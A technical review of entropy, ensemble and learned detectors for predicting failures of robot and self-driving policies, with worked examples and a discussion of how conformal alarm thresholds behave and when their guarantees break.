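A car that is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or right, with clear road on both sides, has one bit of action entropy and is in no danger. Variety of this kind can accompany better driving. *MeanFuser* (2026) describes a driving planner that proposes several trajectories at once. Its diversity measure compares the areas the car would cover on each trajectory, and ranges from 0 if the trajectories coincide to 1 if they have no area in common. Changing how the planner generates its proposals raised both their diversity and its driving score.

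Entropy is also high where the choice of action hardly matters. On an empty motorway, a car can speed up slightly, slow down slightly or drift a little within its lane. An entropy-regularized policy uses all of these options because they barely reduce its expected reward.

Missing a failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. When the vision system mistakes pavement for road with 99% confidence, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Ordinary training does not ensure that a neural network becomes less confident on inputs unlike its training data, so an entropy alarm may fail to go off when it matters most.

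The training bonus can also change the entropy without changing what the controller has learned. Suppose braking is worth 1 more than steering. At temperature 0.2, the softmax policy brakes 99.3% of the time and has an entropy of 0.06 bits. At temperature 1, it brakes 73% of the time and has an entropy of 0.84 bits. An alarm set at 0.5 bits would sound for the second controller but not the first, although both assign the same values to the two actions. SAC's automatic tuning pushes the average entropy towards a preset target regardless of how well the controller drives, so only differences in entropy between states can be informative.

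### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as critical if the controller's choice of action matters greatly. A car on a highway with no other vehicles nearby can do many things safely, but it has to slow down at once if a car ahead of it brakes hard. A good policy therefore has low action entropy in an emergency.

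They give two ways to find such states. One picks out states where the policy's entropy is below a threshold. The other compares the value of the best action with the average over all actions:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold. If braking is worth 0 and three other actions are worth −100, the gap is 75. If the four actions are worth 10, 10, 9.9 and 9.7, it is 0.1.

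Huang, Bhatia and colleagues found the second method more reliable, because a policy may learn to raise its entropy by exploiting the way the simulator works. They give the example of action clipping, in which the simulator cuts commands back to the permitted range. Suppose the simulator treats any brake command above 1 as 1, and the policy draws its commands from a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The car then brakes fully about 98% of the time, but the policy's entropy is still 2.1 nats, three times that of a uniform choice over the permitted range from −1 to 1.

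A high-entropy alarm therefore tends to sound on the empty motorway and stay silent in an emergency. Restricting it to critical states is meant to correct this, but it causes two new problems. First, the alarm can sound when the car has safe options. At the obstacle, suppose left and right are worth 10 each and straight ahead is worth −100. The value gap is 37, so the state is critical, and the alarm sounds even though both turns are safe. Second, the restricted alarm can miss danger. If a car has not learned that red lights matter, its critic assigns similar values to stopping and driving on. The softmax policy then has high entropy, but the alarm stays silent because the value gap is small.

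Huang, Bhatia and colleagues rely on people to notice such omissions. They propose showing users the states that a policy treats as critical before they decide whether to deploy it. In a test with 72 participants and the video game Pong, participants trusted a policy significantly less if it took a wrong action in a critical state. A missing critical state did not significantly lower their trust, perhaps because an omission is harder to notice than a mistake.

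### Policy entropy as a detector of unfamiliar states

An early proposal used entropy to detect unfamiliar situations instead of failures. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that, because good behaviour is mostly non-random, training should lower a policy's entropy in the states it visits and leave entropy higher in out-of-distribution states, which are unlike those in training.

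They tested this on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through computer-generated levels. They trained 40 policies with PPO, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. They then measured how well entropy separated states in the training levels from states in new ones. The median AUROC was 0.63, ranging from 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors that used only the images, not the policy, had medians between 0.65 and 0.69.

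Policies saved after the first of 150 training updates did better, with a median of 0.74. This counts against the original reasoning, because one update had barely begun to lower entropy in familiar states. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network represents general features of the image early in training and later concentrates on features that help it play. If so, the early policy's entropy mainly measures how unusual the image is. An engineer could keep the early policy as a separate monitor, but its entropy would not measure the uncertainty of the policy in control.

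The test also counts every state in a new level as a case to detect, even if the policy plays that level perfectly. A car that sounded an alarm on every unfamiliar street would do well on such a test, but it would raise too many false alarms to be usable as a taxi.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same task from different random starting weights. In familiar states, the training data push the networks towards the same answer. In unfamiliar states, the data constrain them less, so their answers tend to differ. The spread of their answers therefore gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For $M$ critics with average $\bar Q$, a common measure is the standard deviation

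$$\sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(Q_m(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

Suppose five critics estimate the value of a left turn at 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2, a standard deviation of 0.14. On an unfamiliar street, the same critics might give 3, 12, −5, 8 and 20, a standard deviation of 8.4. Unlike entropy, this disagreement stays low when the critics all rate two actions as equally good, but it can also be low when they all make the same error.

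In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared ensembles with two methods that need only one network instead of several. Dropout runs the network several times, each time switching off a random set of its units, and measures how much the output varies. DropConnect switches off random connections instead. The test tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum and playing Pong. To create unfamiliar conditions, they changed the gravity, lengths, masses or forces in the first two tasks and corrupted the images in Pong.

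The benchmark paper concludes that ensembles did best on Cartpole and Pong, while dropout did best on the pendulum. The ensemble's lead on Cartpole was small. With a pole four times the normal length, it averaged an AUROC of 0.883 over five trials, against 0.880 for DropConnect, although its results varied less. On Pong, the ensemble was much better at detecting motion blur (0.91 against 0.71 in the best trials), but the two methods were about level on random image noise. On the pendulum, the best AUROC was 0.73 for dropout and 0.62 for the ensemble. The benchmark did not include policy entropy, so it doesn't establish that ensembles outperform entropy.

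Ensembles can also miss lasting faults. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out that most tests add fresh noise at every step or change a constant such as gravity. A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors from one step to the next. When they added noise that was correlated over time, leading detectors failed to identify it, including an ensemble that predicts the next state and sounds an alarm when the prediction is wrong. Correlated noise may hardly affect the change from one observation to the next.

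Nasvytis and colleagues instead extract statistical features from a stretch of observations and add up the evidence over time. Suppose a score averages 1.0 normally and 1.5 when the lens is dirty, with a standard deviation of 1 at each step. A single reading has an AUROC of 0.64, and the average of 50 independent readings has an AUROC of 0.99. Averaging works well here because the signal is weak but lasting. It can make a short burst of uncertainty in a long run harder to detect.

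### Averages, peaks and windows in OpenVLA

In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, OpenVLA chooses values for seven quantities: three directions of movement, three rotations and the gripper. It divides the range of each quantity into 256 bins and gives every bin a probability, so the entropy of each quantity lies between 0 and 8 bits.

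The test used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Three suites of ten tasks each vary the position of objects (Spatial), the type of object (Object) or the goal (Goal), and a fourth, LIBERO-10, contains ten longer tasks. The robot attempted each task 50 times. Tang and colleagues used half the runs to tune their scores and the other half to test them.

The simplest score is the average entropy over all steps and all seven quantities. Its AUROC was 0.845 on Spatial but 0.468 on LIBERO-10, where successful runs had slightly higher average entropy than failed ones more often than not.

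Average entropy can be misleading. Suppose a failed run of 300 steps has an entropy of 1 at most steps and 3 during ten steps in which the robot fumbles a grasp. A successful run has an entropy of 1.1 throughout, except for one harmless reading of 4. The average is 1.07 for the failed run and 1.11 for the successful one, so ranking the runs by average entropy would wrongly suggest that the successful run was more likely to fail. Ranking them by maximum entropy would too, since the maximums are 3 and 4.

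Tang and colleagues found that the maximum, the average of the top 5% of readings, and a smoothed maximum all did worse than the mean. Successful runs also contain brief spikes while the robot handles objects.

Their sliding window is a compromise between the two. If $e_t$ is the average entropy of the seven quantities at step $t$, the score is the highest average over any $w$ consecutive steps:

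$$S=\max_t\ \frac1w\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1}e_k.$$

With a window of 70 steps, the failed run in the example scores 1.29 and the successful one 1.14, which is the right order.

The next addition gives more weight to entropy when the movement oscillates. If the command for one of the seven quantities changes sign from one step to the next, its entropy gets a weight of $\alpha$. Otherwise it gets a weight of $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.9$, entropy during a reversal counts nine times as much as entropy during steady movement.

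The last version also learns a separate weight for each of the seven quantities. (These are often called joint weights, though OpenVLA's commands describe the movement of the robot's hand, not its joint angles.) Bayesian optimization, a search method, picks these weights together with $w$ and $\alpha$ to maximize the AUROC on the tuning runs. The table gives the AUROC on the test runs, with OpenVLA's success rate in the last row.

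| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the run | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Sliding window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Oscillation weighting | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Window and oscillation | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All settings tuned, with joint weights | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| Successful runs | 79.6% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 54.2% |

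The window accounts for most of the gain. On LIBERO-10, performance improved as the window grew from 10 to 50 steps, then levelled off between 50 and 90 steps (roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds). The useful signal is therefore a few seconds of raised uncertainty, longer than the "brief spikes" the paper emphasizes.

The evidence for the oscillation weighting is weaker. The weighting adds little by itself, and the search program selected $\alpha=0.05$ on Object and Goal, which gives steady movement 19 times the weight of oscillation, the reverse of what Tang and colleagues intended. The joint weights are easier to interpret because the gripper received the maximum weight in all four suites, and robots often fail by missing or dropping an object.

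Some of the tuning carries over to other tasks. Settings tuned only on Spatial gave an AUROC of 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10. Reaching 0.838 on LIBERO-10 required examples of failure from LIBERO-10 itself. A score that ranks runs well may still classify them poorly. On Object, the fully tuned score classified 69.2% of runs correctly using a threshold set on the tuning runs, barely better than always predicting success.

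These figures measure how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones after they end, not how early it warns of failure, because the highest-scoring window may come after the robot has dropped the object. Run length could also inflate the result. If the simulator ends successful runs early but runs failed ones to the time limit, the failed runs have more windows, so their maximum score tends to be higher by chance.

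### Learning when to ask for help

A detector can also learn from examples which patterns of uncertainty precede trouble. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains one for $\pi_0$-FAST, a vision-language-action model that generates each short plan as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text. For every token, INSIGHT computes the improbability of the chosen token, the entropy, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small neural network then takes these values for the whole sequence and predicts whether the robot needs help at that step.

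INSIGHT computes its epistemic estimate from the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and treats higher scores as more evidence. For $K$ options with evidence $\alpha_k$, the estimate is $K/\sum_k(\alpha_k+1)$. Scores of 10 and 10 give the same even split as scores of 1 and 1, but the estimate is 0.09 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. One weakness is that standard training does not directly tie the level of the scores to how much the model has learned, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities, and hence the usual training loss, unchanged.

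The experimenters recorded 160 runs of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They labelled a step as needing help if the robot's action did not advance the task, a judgement they acknowledge is subjective. They also trained a version with labels only for whether each run had succeeded. For comparison, they set a simple threshold on entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. A second set of 469 runs used new object positions and unfamiliar objects. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of steps needing help that raised an alarm.

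| Detector | Familiar: precision | Familiar: recall | Changed: precision | Changed: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, labels for each step | 80% | 78% | 73% | 43% |
| INSIGHT, labels for each run | 85% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold | 32% | 82% | 45% | 75% |

The reported figures imply that about 27% of steps needed help in the familiar setting and 43% in the changed one. Random alarms would have been correct at those same rates, so the entropy threshold's precision was barely better than chance in both settings. INSIGHT was far more precise, but in the changed setting it missed more than half of the steps that needed help.

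Karli and colleagues credit the improvement to using the sequence of uncertainties instead of a single number. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since INSIGHT also has more kinds of input and learns a flexible rule from labelled examples. Labelling individual steps clearly matters, because a detector given the same inputs but trained only on the outcome of each run raised alarms much less readily. In a separate timing test, the detector trained on step labels raised an alarm at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% in successful ones, compared with 11% and 1% for the detector trained on outcomes.

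### Reading only the movements

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from the planned movements themselves, not their probabilities. Many robot models produce a plan of several movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. ActProbe measures the mean squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. It also measures the overall size of the commands in the new plan, because oversized corrections often precede failure. For a model such as OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time, it compares consecutive movements instead.

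Comparing plans distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that can have the same entropy. A robot that picks one of two coffee pots at random and then reaches for it has consistent plans, while a robot that switches between the pots at every step has plans that keep changing, and it may pick up neither. The comparison cannot detect a robot that steadily reaches for the wrong object. The size of the commands is also an ambiguous sign of failure, since an emergency stop requires a large command too.

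A small neural network combines both measurements with the elapsed time and the task instruction. Huang, Li and colleagues tested it with four robot models in simulation, using only the first quarter of each run. On new tasks, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, averaging 0.74, while SAFE-MLP, which reads the robot model's internal activations, averaged 0.65. On tasks that had appeared in training, the network averaged 0.77 and SAFE-MLP 0.76. The activations also encode the scene's appearance, which may explain why a detector that relies on them does worse on new tasks.

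One comparison tested how well the spread of several plans, all generated by a robot model for the same moment, predicts failure without training a detector on them. The entropy of the plans, a measure from the detector FIPER, had an AUROC of 0.59 on familiar tasks and 0.61 on new ones. The mean squared distance between the plans did better, at 0.61 and 0.68, and ActProbe reached 0.70 and 0.72.

Results on a real humanoid robot were much less encouraging. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 trials, meaning that it raised an alarm when the robot failed or stayed silent when it succeeded. SAFE-MLP was right in five trials, and another detector in one. ActProbe had the highest score, but that was no better than random guessing. ActProbe had not been trained on the real robot, and 24 trials give only a rough estimate.

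### The spread of planned trajectories in driving

For cars, the counterpart is to compare several planned trajectories and sound an alarm when they diverge. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the 100 moments of highest uncertainty in a simulated driving test. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them. Of the 100 moments, seven involved a collision and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour. If only those 16 count as failures, the other 84 were false alarms. High uncertainty seems to mark demanding situations, but we can't tell how well it predicts collisions without knowing how often they happen when uncertainty is lower.

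Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested two planners, UniAD and VAD, on recorded city drives from the nuScenes dataset. Each planner proposed a path for the next three seconds, and the plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within a metre of another road user. About 8% of plans did. The researchers trained five versions of each planner and measured the variance of the endpoints of their five paths. Each version proposes a single path, so the variance measures disagreement between networks, not the entropy of one random policy.

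The spread of endpoints had an AUROC of 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD. Repeating UniAD's planning with dropout gave 0.64. A monitor that uses the planner's internal data and the predicted distance to every road user reached 0.90 for UniAD and 0.91 for VAD. With each method set to catch half of UniAD's collisions, 13% of the dropout-based alarms would have been correct, compared with 63% of the monitor's.

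The endpoints are a poor guide to danger because they leave out everything else on the road. Five planners might disagree harmlessly by ten metres about how far the car should travel on an empty street, yet all choose a path that passes 20 centimetres from a van in traffic. Even a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path did better than the spread, with an AUROC of 0.79 for UniAD and 0.72 for VAD.

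The gap widened in simulated emergencies, where the car's own movements affected what happened next. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.50, and the monitor had 0.87. When the monitor's alarm triggered the brakes, UniAD's collision rate fell from 64% to 24%. The simple overlap rule reduced it to 33%.

Those scenarios all contained danger, so they could not show how often the monitor would brake unnecessarily. On the recorded drives, when set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected only 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes across four planners. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that it is ready for real roads.

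### What entropy needs beside it

The probabilities become more useful once each action also has an estimated cost. Suppose the car has $M$ critics that engineers trained separately. A simple score is the value that the policy can expect to lose by following its own probabilities, averaged over the critics:

$$L(s)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\max_b Q_m(s,b)-Q_m(s,a)\Big).$$

None of these studies tested this exact score, but it shows how the missing information changes the result. At the obstacle with clear road on both sides, every critic values left and right at 10, so the score is 0 even though the entropy is one bit. On the empty motorway, the four actions are worth 10, 10, 9.9 and 9.7, so choosing evenly among them gives a score of only 0.1.

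On the strange street, one critic might value left at 10 and right at −100, while another reverses these values. Under either critic, a coin toss averages 55 less than the best action, so the score is 55. If both critics value braking at 5, always braking would lower the score to 5 and also identify braking as the better action.

The score can even detect some mistakes that the policy makes with high confidence. Suppose the policy steers right with 99% probability, and four of five critics assign that turn a value of 10, the highest of any action. If the fifth critic assigns it −100 and assigns another action 10, the score is about 22, although the entropy is only 0.08 bits. As with OpenVLA, averaging the score over a few seconds could keep a single noisy reading from triggering the alarm.

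If all five critics make the same mistake, the score is zero and the car keeps driving. Detecting a shared mistake requires information from outside the critics, such as a record of past failures. In the nuScenes test, between 11% and 21% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. The version of the monitor that reads only the planner's internal data was trained on earlier collisions, and it still ranked most of these cases above normal driving, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89. However, at a setting that raised false alarms on 10% of safe plans, it caught fewer of these collisions than of those involving detected objects.

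## Setting an alarm threshold with a known error rate

A monitor that ranks dangerous runs above safe ones still needs a threshold for sounding the alarm. An engineer who picks the threshold by eye doesn't know how often the alarm will be false. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known limit, provided that future runs resemble the past ones.

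### Ranking risk and measuring it

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a robot reports a 99% and a 98% chance of success before two runs that succeed, and 97% and 96% before two that fail. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, yet anyone who believed the numbers would have let all four runs go ahead. A second robot always reports 70% and succeeds on 70% of its runs. Its number is accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it doesn't help in choosing which runs to stop.

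The second robot is well calibrated. If $C$ is the reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, calibration means that

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid C=c)=c\quad\text{for every } c.$$

Checking this directly would take many runs at each confidence level. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore sort $N$ runs by confidence, divide them into equal groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and compute the *expected calibration error*:

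$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{success rate in }B_m-\text{mean confidence in }B_m\big|.$$

They also use the *Brier score*, the average of $(C-Y)^2$. With two groups of two runs, the first robot has a calibration error of 0.49 and a Brier score of 0.47. The second has a calibration error of 0 but a Brier score of 0.21, because the Brier score is also higher when a forecast does not separate good runs from bad ones.

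Zollo and Zemel measured the confidence of several vision-language-action models in the LIBERO simulator, using the average probability of the action tokens the model chose. With OpenVLA, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that the model can still assign high probability to its next movement after a mistake such as knocking over a bottle. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far steadily improved the Brier score but generally worsened the calibration error. The average became better at ranking runs by their chance of success but less accurate as an estimate of that chance. Near the end, even the least confident runs had high average confidence, although almost none of them succeeded.

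*Platt scaling* can correct such numbers. It replaces a score $c$ with $1/(1+e^{-(ac+b)})$ and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit runs with known outcomes. If $a$ is positive, the order of the runs stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) applies Platt scaling to a measure of unfamiliarity. It attaches random labels of +1 or −1 to moments in successful demonstrations and trains a network to predict them. For a situation that occurs $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ labels, and the expected square of that average is $1/n$, so a large output marks a rare situation. Platt scaling converts this output into a probability of success, which requires failed runs as well as successful ones. Failed runs are expensive to collect on a physical robot, but a threshold that limits false alarms can be set using successful runs alone.

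### A threshold from 50 successful runs

For a false-alarm target of 10%, the conformal procedure is as follows.

1. Collect 50 successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Reduce each run to one number, such as its highest score at any moment.
3. Sort the 50 numbers.
4. Compute $k=\lceil(50+1)(1-0.1)\rceil=\lceil45.9\rceil=46$.
5. Use the 46th smallest number as the threshold, and sound the alarm when a new run's score exceeds it.

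If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 50, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It triggers the alarm only if it lands in places 47 to 51, so the probability of a false alarm is $5/51=9.8\%$. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the detector is poor. The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the 51 runs would not change the probability of what the engineer observes.

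The extra 1 in step 4 accounts for the new run. Without it, the threshold would be the 45th smallest score and the false-alarm rate would be 11.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected version, so it treats its error level as approximate. The correction matters more when there are few runs. With $M$ runs, the lowest limit the procedure can guarantee is $1/(M+1)$, which is 9.1% for ten runs. Guaranteeing a limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

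The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineer might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. For continuous scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 15% is about 11%.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so the guarantee does not limit missed failures. A detector that assigns each run a random number would meet the 10% target and catch only about 10% of failures. As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes, a guarantee on detection would also need failed runs for calibration. With 50 failed runs, an alarm at or above the fifth-smallest failure score would miss at most 9.8% of similar failures. However, that threshold might cause a false alarm rate far above 10%, and the next failure may be of a kind not seen in the 50 runs.

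### How many alarms are real

Suppose 2% of runs fail, and the alarm detects 80% of failures and sounds on 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, there are 20 failures and 980 successes. The alarm sounds for 16 of the failures and 98 of the successes, so the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{16}{16+98}\approx14\%.$$

A 10% false-alarm rate therefore does not make an alarm 90% likely to be right. *SAFE* (2025), the paper that introduced the SAFE-MLP detector, can be misread this way because it describes an alarm as a declaration of failure "with nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm target. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of failure from 2% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.5%.

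If half the runs failed, as in many robot benchmarks, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when 2% of runs fail, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1.6% while still detecting the same share of failures. Calibrating for that rate requires at least 61 successful runs, and the detector would usually miss more failures at the higher threshold.

### FIPER: two signals that must agree

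*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that learns from successful runs alone. It combines a measure of how unfamiliar the robot's observations are with the entropy of the robot's plans.

For the first signal, FIPER passes the camera images through the policy's own image encoder and feeds the result to two more networks. One has fixed random weights. The other learns from successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which is small for familiar observations and tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

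For the second signal, the policy generates a batch of plans, for example 32, at each planning step. FIPER divides space into cells and calculates what share of the plans put the gripper in each cell at each future moment. It computes the entropy of these shares and adds it up over the length of the plan. If 16 plans pass an obstacle on the left in one cell and 16 pass it on the right in another, the entropy at that moment is 1 bit, however far apart the two cells are. If all 32 plans put the gripper in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, even though those plans are much more orderly.

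FIPER sums each signal over a window of recent planning steps, so that one odd image or one scattered batch is less likely to set off the alarm. The alarm sounds only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same step. An unfamiliar object does not trigger it if the plans stay orderly, and neither does having several routes to choose from in a familiar scene. Requiring both signals also preserves the conformal guarantee, because any false alarm from the combined test would also be a false alarm from each signal alone.

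The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). The researchers changed object sizes, positions and starting arrangements to cause failures. They calibrated on 50 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task.

Four existing detectors served as baselines. PCA-kmeans measures the distance to clusters of familiar observations, and logpZO estimates how likely an observation is under a learned distribution. RND-A flags unfamiliar actions, and STAC compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns after it, and guessing scores 0.5. Warning time is given as a share of the maximum run length and covers only detected failures.

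| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 99% | 24% | 9% |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 55% | 84% | 35% |
| RND-A | 0.62 | 43% | 80% | 34% |
| STAC | 0.68 | 52% | 83% | 42% |
| FIPER, observations only | 0.67 | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| FIPER, entropy only | 0.74 | 92% | 56% | 25% |
| FIPER, both | 0.78 | 92% | 65% | 30% |

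FIPER was the most accurate, and it warned earlier than any baseline except PCA-kmeans, which raised false alarms on most successful runs. The benefit of combining the signals is less certain. On the three simulated tasks, combining them improved accuracy by at most 0.01 over entropy alone. Most of the gain came from the chair task, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96, but that task had only 20 test runs.

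FIPER's false-alarm rate of 35% is also far above the targets of 1% to 10% used for calibration. For the results in the table, the researchers set a separate threshold for each moment of a run, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. They chose each detector's threshold type and window length by its test results. With a threshold that the guarantee covers, FIPER's balanced accuracy was still 0.78, but it caught 72% of failures, gave false alarms on 16% of successes and warned at 47% of the maximum run length. The 16% rate is still above the targets, mainly because the tests included changed conditions. The researchers also trained the observation signal on the same runs they used for calibration, which tends to make those runs look too familiar and the threshold too low.

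If 2% of runs failed and the rates in the table still held, about one FIPER alarm in 20 would be real. That share would be lower if the alarm sounded when either signal fired. With the same type of threshold, that rule caught every failure but also raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) later tested FIPER's two signals separately, mostly on larger and newer policies. These policies turn random noise into a plan through a series of small corrections. The paper also introduced a new score, which measures how much the corrections of two copies of the policy differ when both begin from the same starting point. The new score had a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for FIPER's entropy signal. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 54% for FIPER's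 observation signal. However, it requires a second copy of the policy and, in the standard setup, 53% more computing time per plan. The study did not test FIPER's rule that both signals must fire.

### SAFE and SAFECAST under changed conditions

The SAFE detector learns from both successful and failed runs, and computes a failure score from the policy's internal activations at every step. In simulation, SAFE was trained on some tasks and tested on others. Its two versions had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on the new tasks, while the best alternative, which compares activations with those from earlier runs, reached 0.74. Average token entropy scored 0.54 on the two models that provide token probabilities.

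SAFE sets its threshold at each moment by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run's score should stay below the threshold throughout the run with probability $1-\alpha$. SAFE calibrated the threshold on tasks from training and applied it to new ones. The limit on false alarms holds only for the training tasks, so the evidence for the threshold's performance on new tasks is purely experimental.

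Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare SAFE for changed conditions. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the unchanged policy again and record what happens. They use these extra runs to train the detector, set its threshold, or both. They then test it under further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting.

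The table gives F1 scores, averaged over false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of alarms that are real and $R$ is the share of failures detected.

| Policy and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST, training only | SAFECAST, training and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
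| $\pi_0$, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The extra runs helped in all four settings, and most of the gain in F1 came from training on them. On the real arm with $\pi_0$, however, raising an alarm on every run would have given a higher F1 than any of the detectors. This would be useless in practice, but it scores well because about 58% of those runs failed and the detectors missed many of the failures. At a false-alarm target of 10%, SAFE's F1 there was 0.17. If its alarms were at least as accurate as chance, it caught roughly one failure in ten, and full SAFECAST caught about one in five.

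In simulation, adding other kinds of change to the pool, such as different lighting and table textures, generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. Calibrating on a mix of scenes can guarantee an average false-alarm rate only for that same mix. If 30% of the calibration runs are cluttered, an overall rate of 10% could mean 2% in tidy scenes and 29% in cluttered ones. A robot that moves to a permanently cluttered kitchen would then have a false-alarm rate of 29%.

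### What breaks the guarantee

A robot's scores at neighbouring time steps depend on each other, so 50 runs of 300 steps give fewer than 15,000 independent examples. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold that 1% of individual steps exceed. Over 100 steps, the chance of a false alarm is 63% if the steps are independent and 1% if they all cross the threshold together, and the engineer can't tell from the per-step rate which case applies. Keeping only each run's highest score solves this problem, because the procedure then compares whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this after smoothing the scores to remove brief spikes. The runs can still depend on each other. Fifty runs from one afternoon share the same light and worn gripper, so they are weak evidence about scores next month.

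The same paper warns that changed surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all make the real error rate differ from the calibrated one. Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 10% false alarms. If a dirty lens raises every score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 22%. An engineer can notice this by counting alarms on runs that turn out well. A change that lowers the scores is harder to notice, because false alarms fall and the system seems to have improved. If failed runs normally score two standard deviations above successful ones, a drop of half a standard deviation in every score reduces false alarms to 4% but also reduces detection from 76% to 59%.

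Updating the policy can have either effect. More training may concentrate its action probabilities, which lowers its entropy in all runs, including those that fail. It also changes the internal activations that SAFE uses as input. The old calibration runs came from a different controller, so the engineer needs new ones and may have to retrain the detector. SAFE and SAFECAST avoid this problem in their tests by leaving the policy unchanged.

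*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* suggests recalibrating or adapting the threshold in long deployments. But if every alarm stops the run, recalibration raises the false alarm rate, because the interrupted runs never count as successes and the new calibration set lacks the highest scores. Even if nothing else changes, a false alarm rate of 10% rises to 19% after one recalibration and 27% after two. To avoid this, the engineer has to let some of these runs continue under supervision, or have someone judge whether they would have succeeded.

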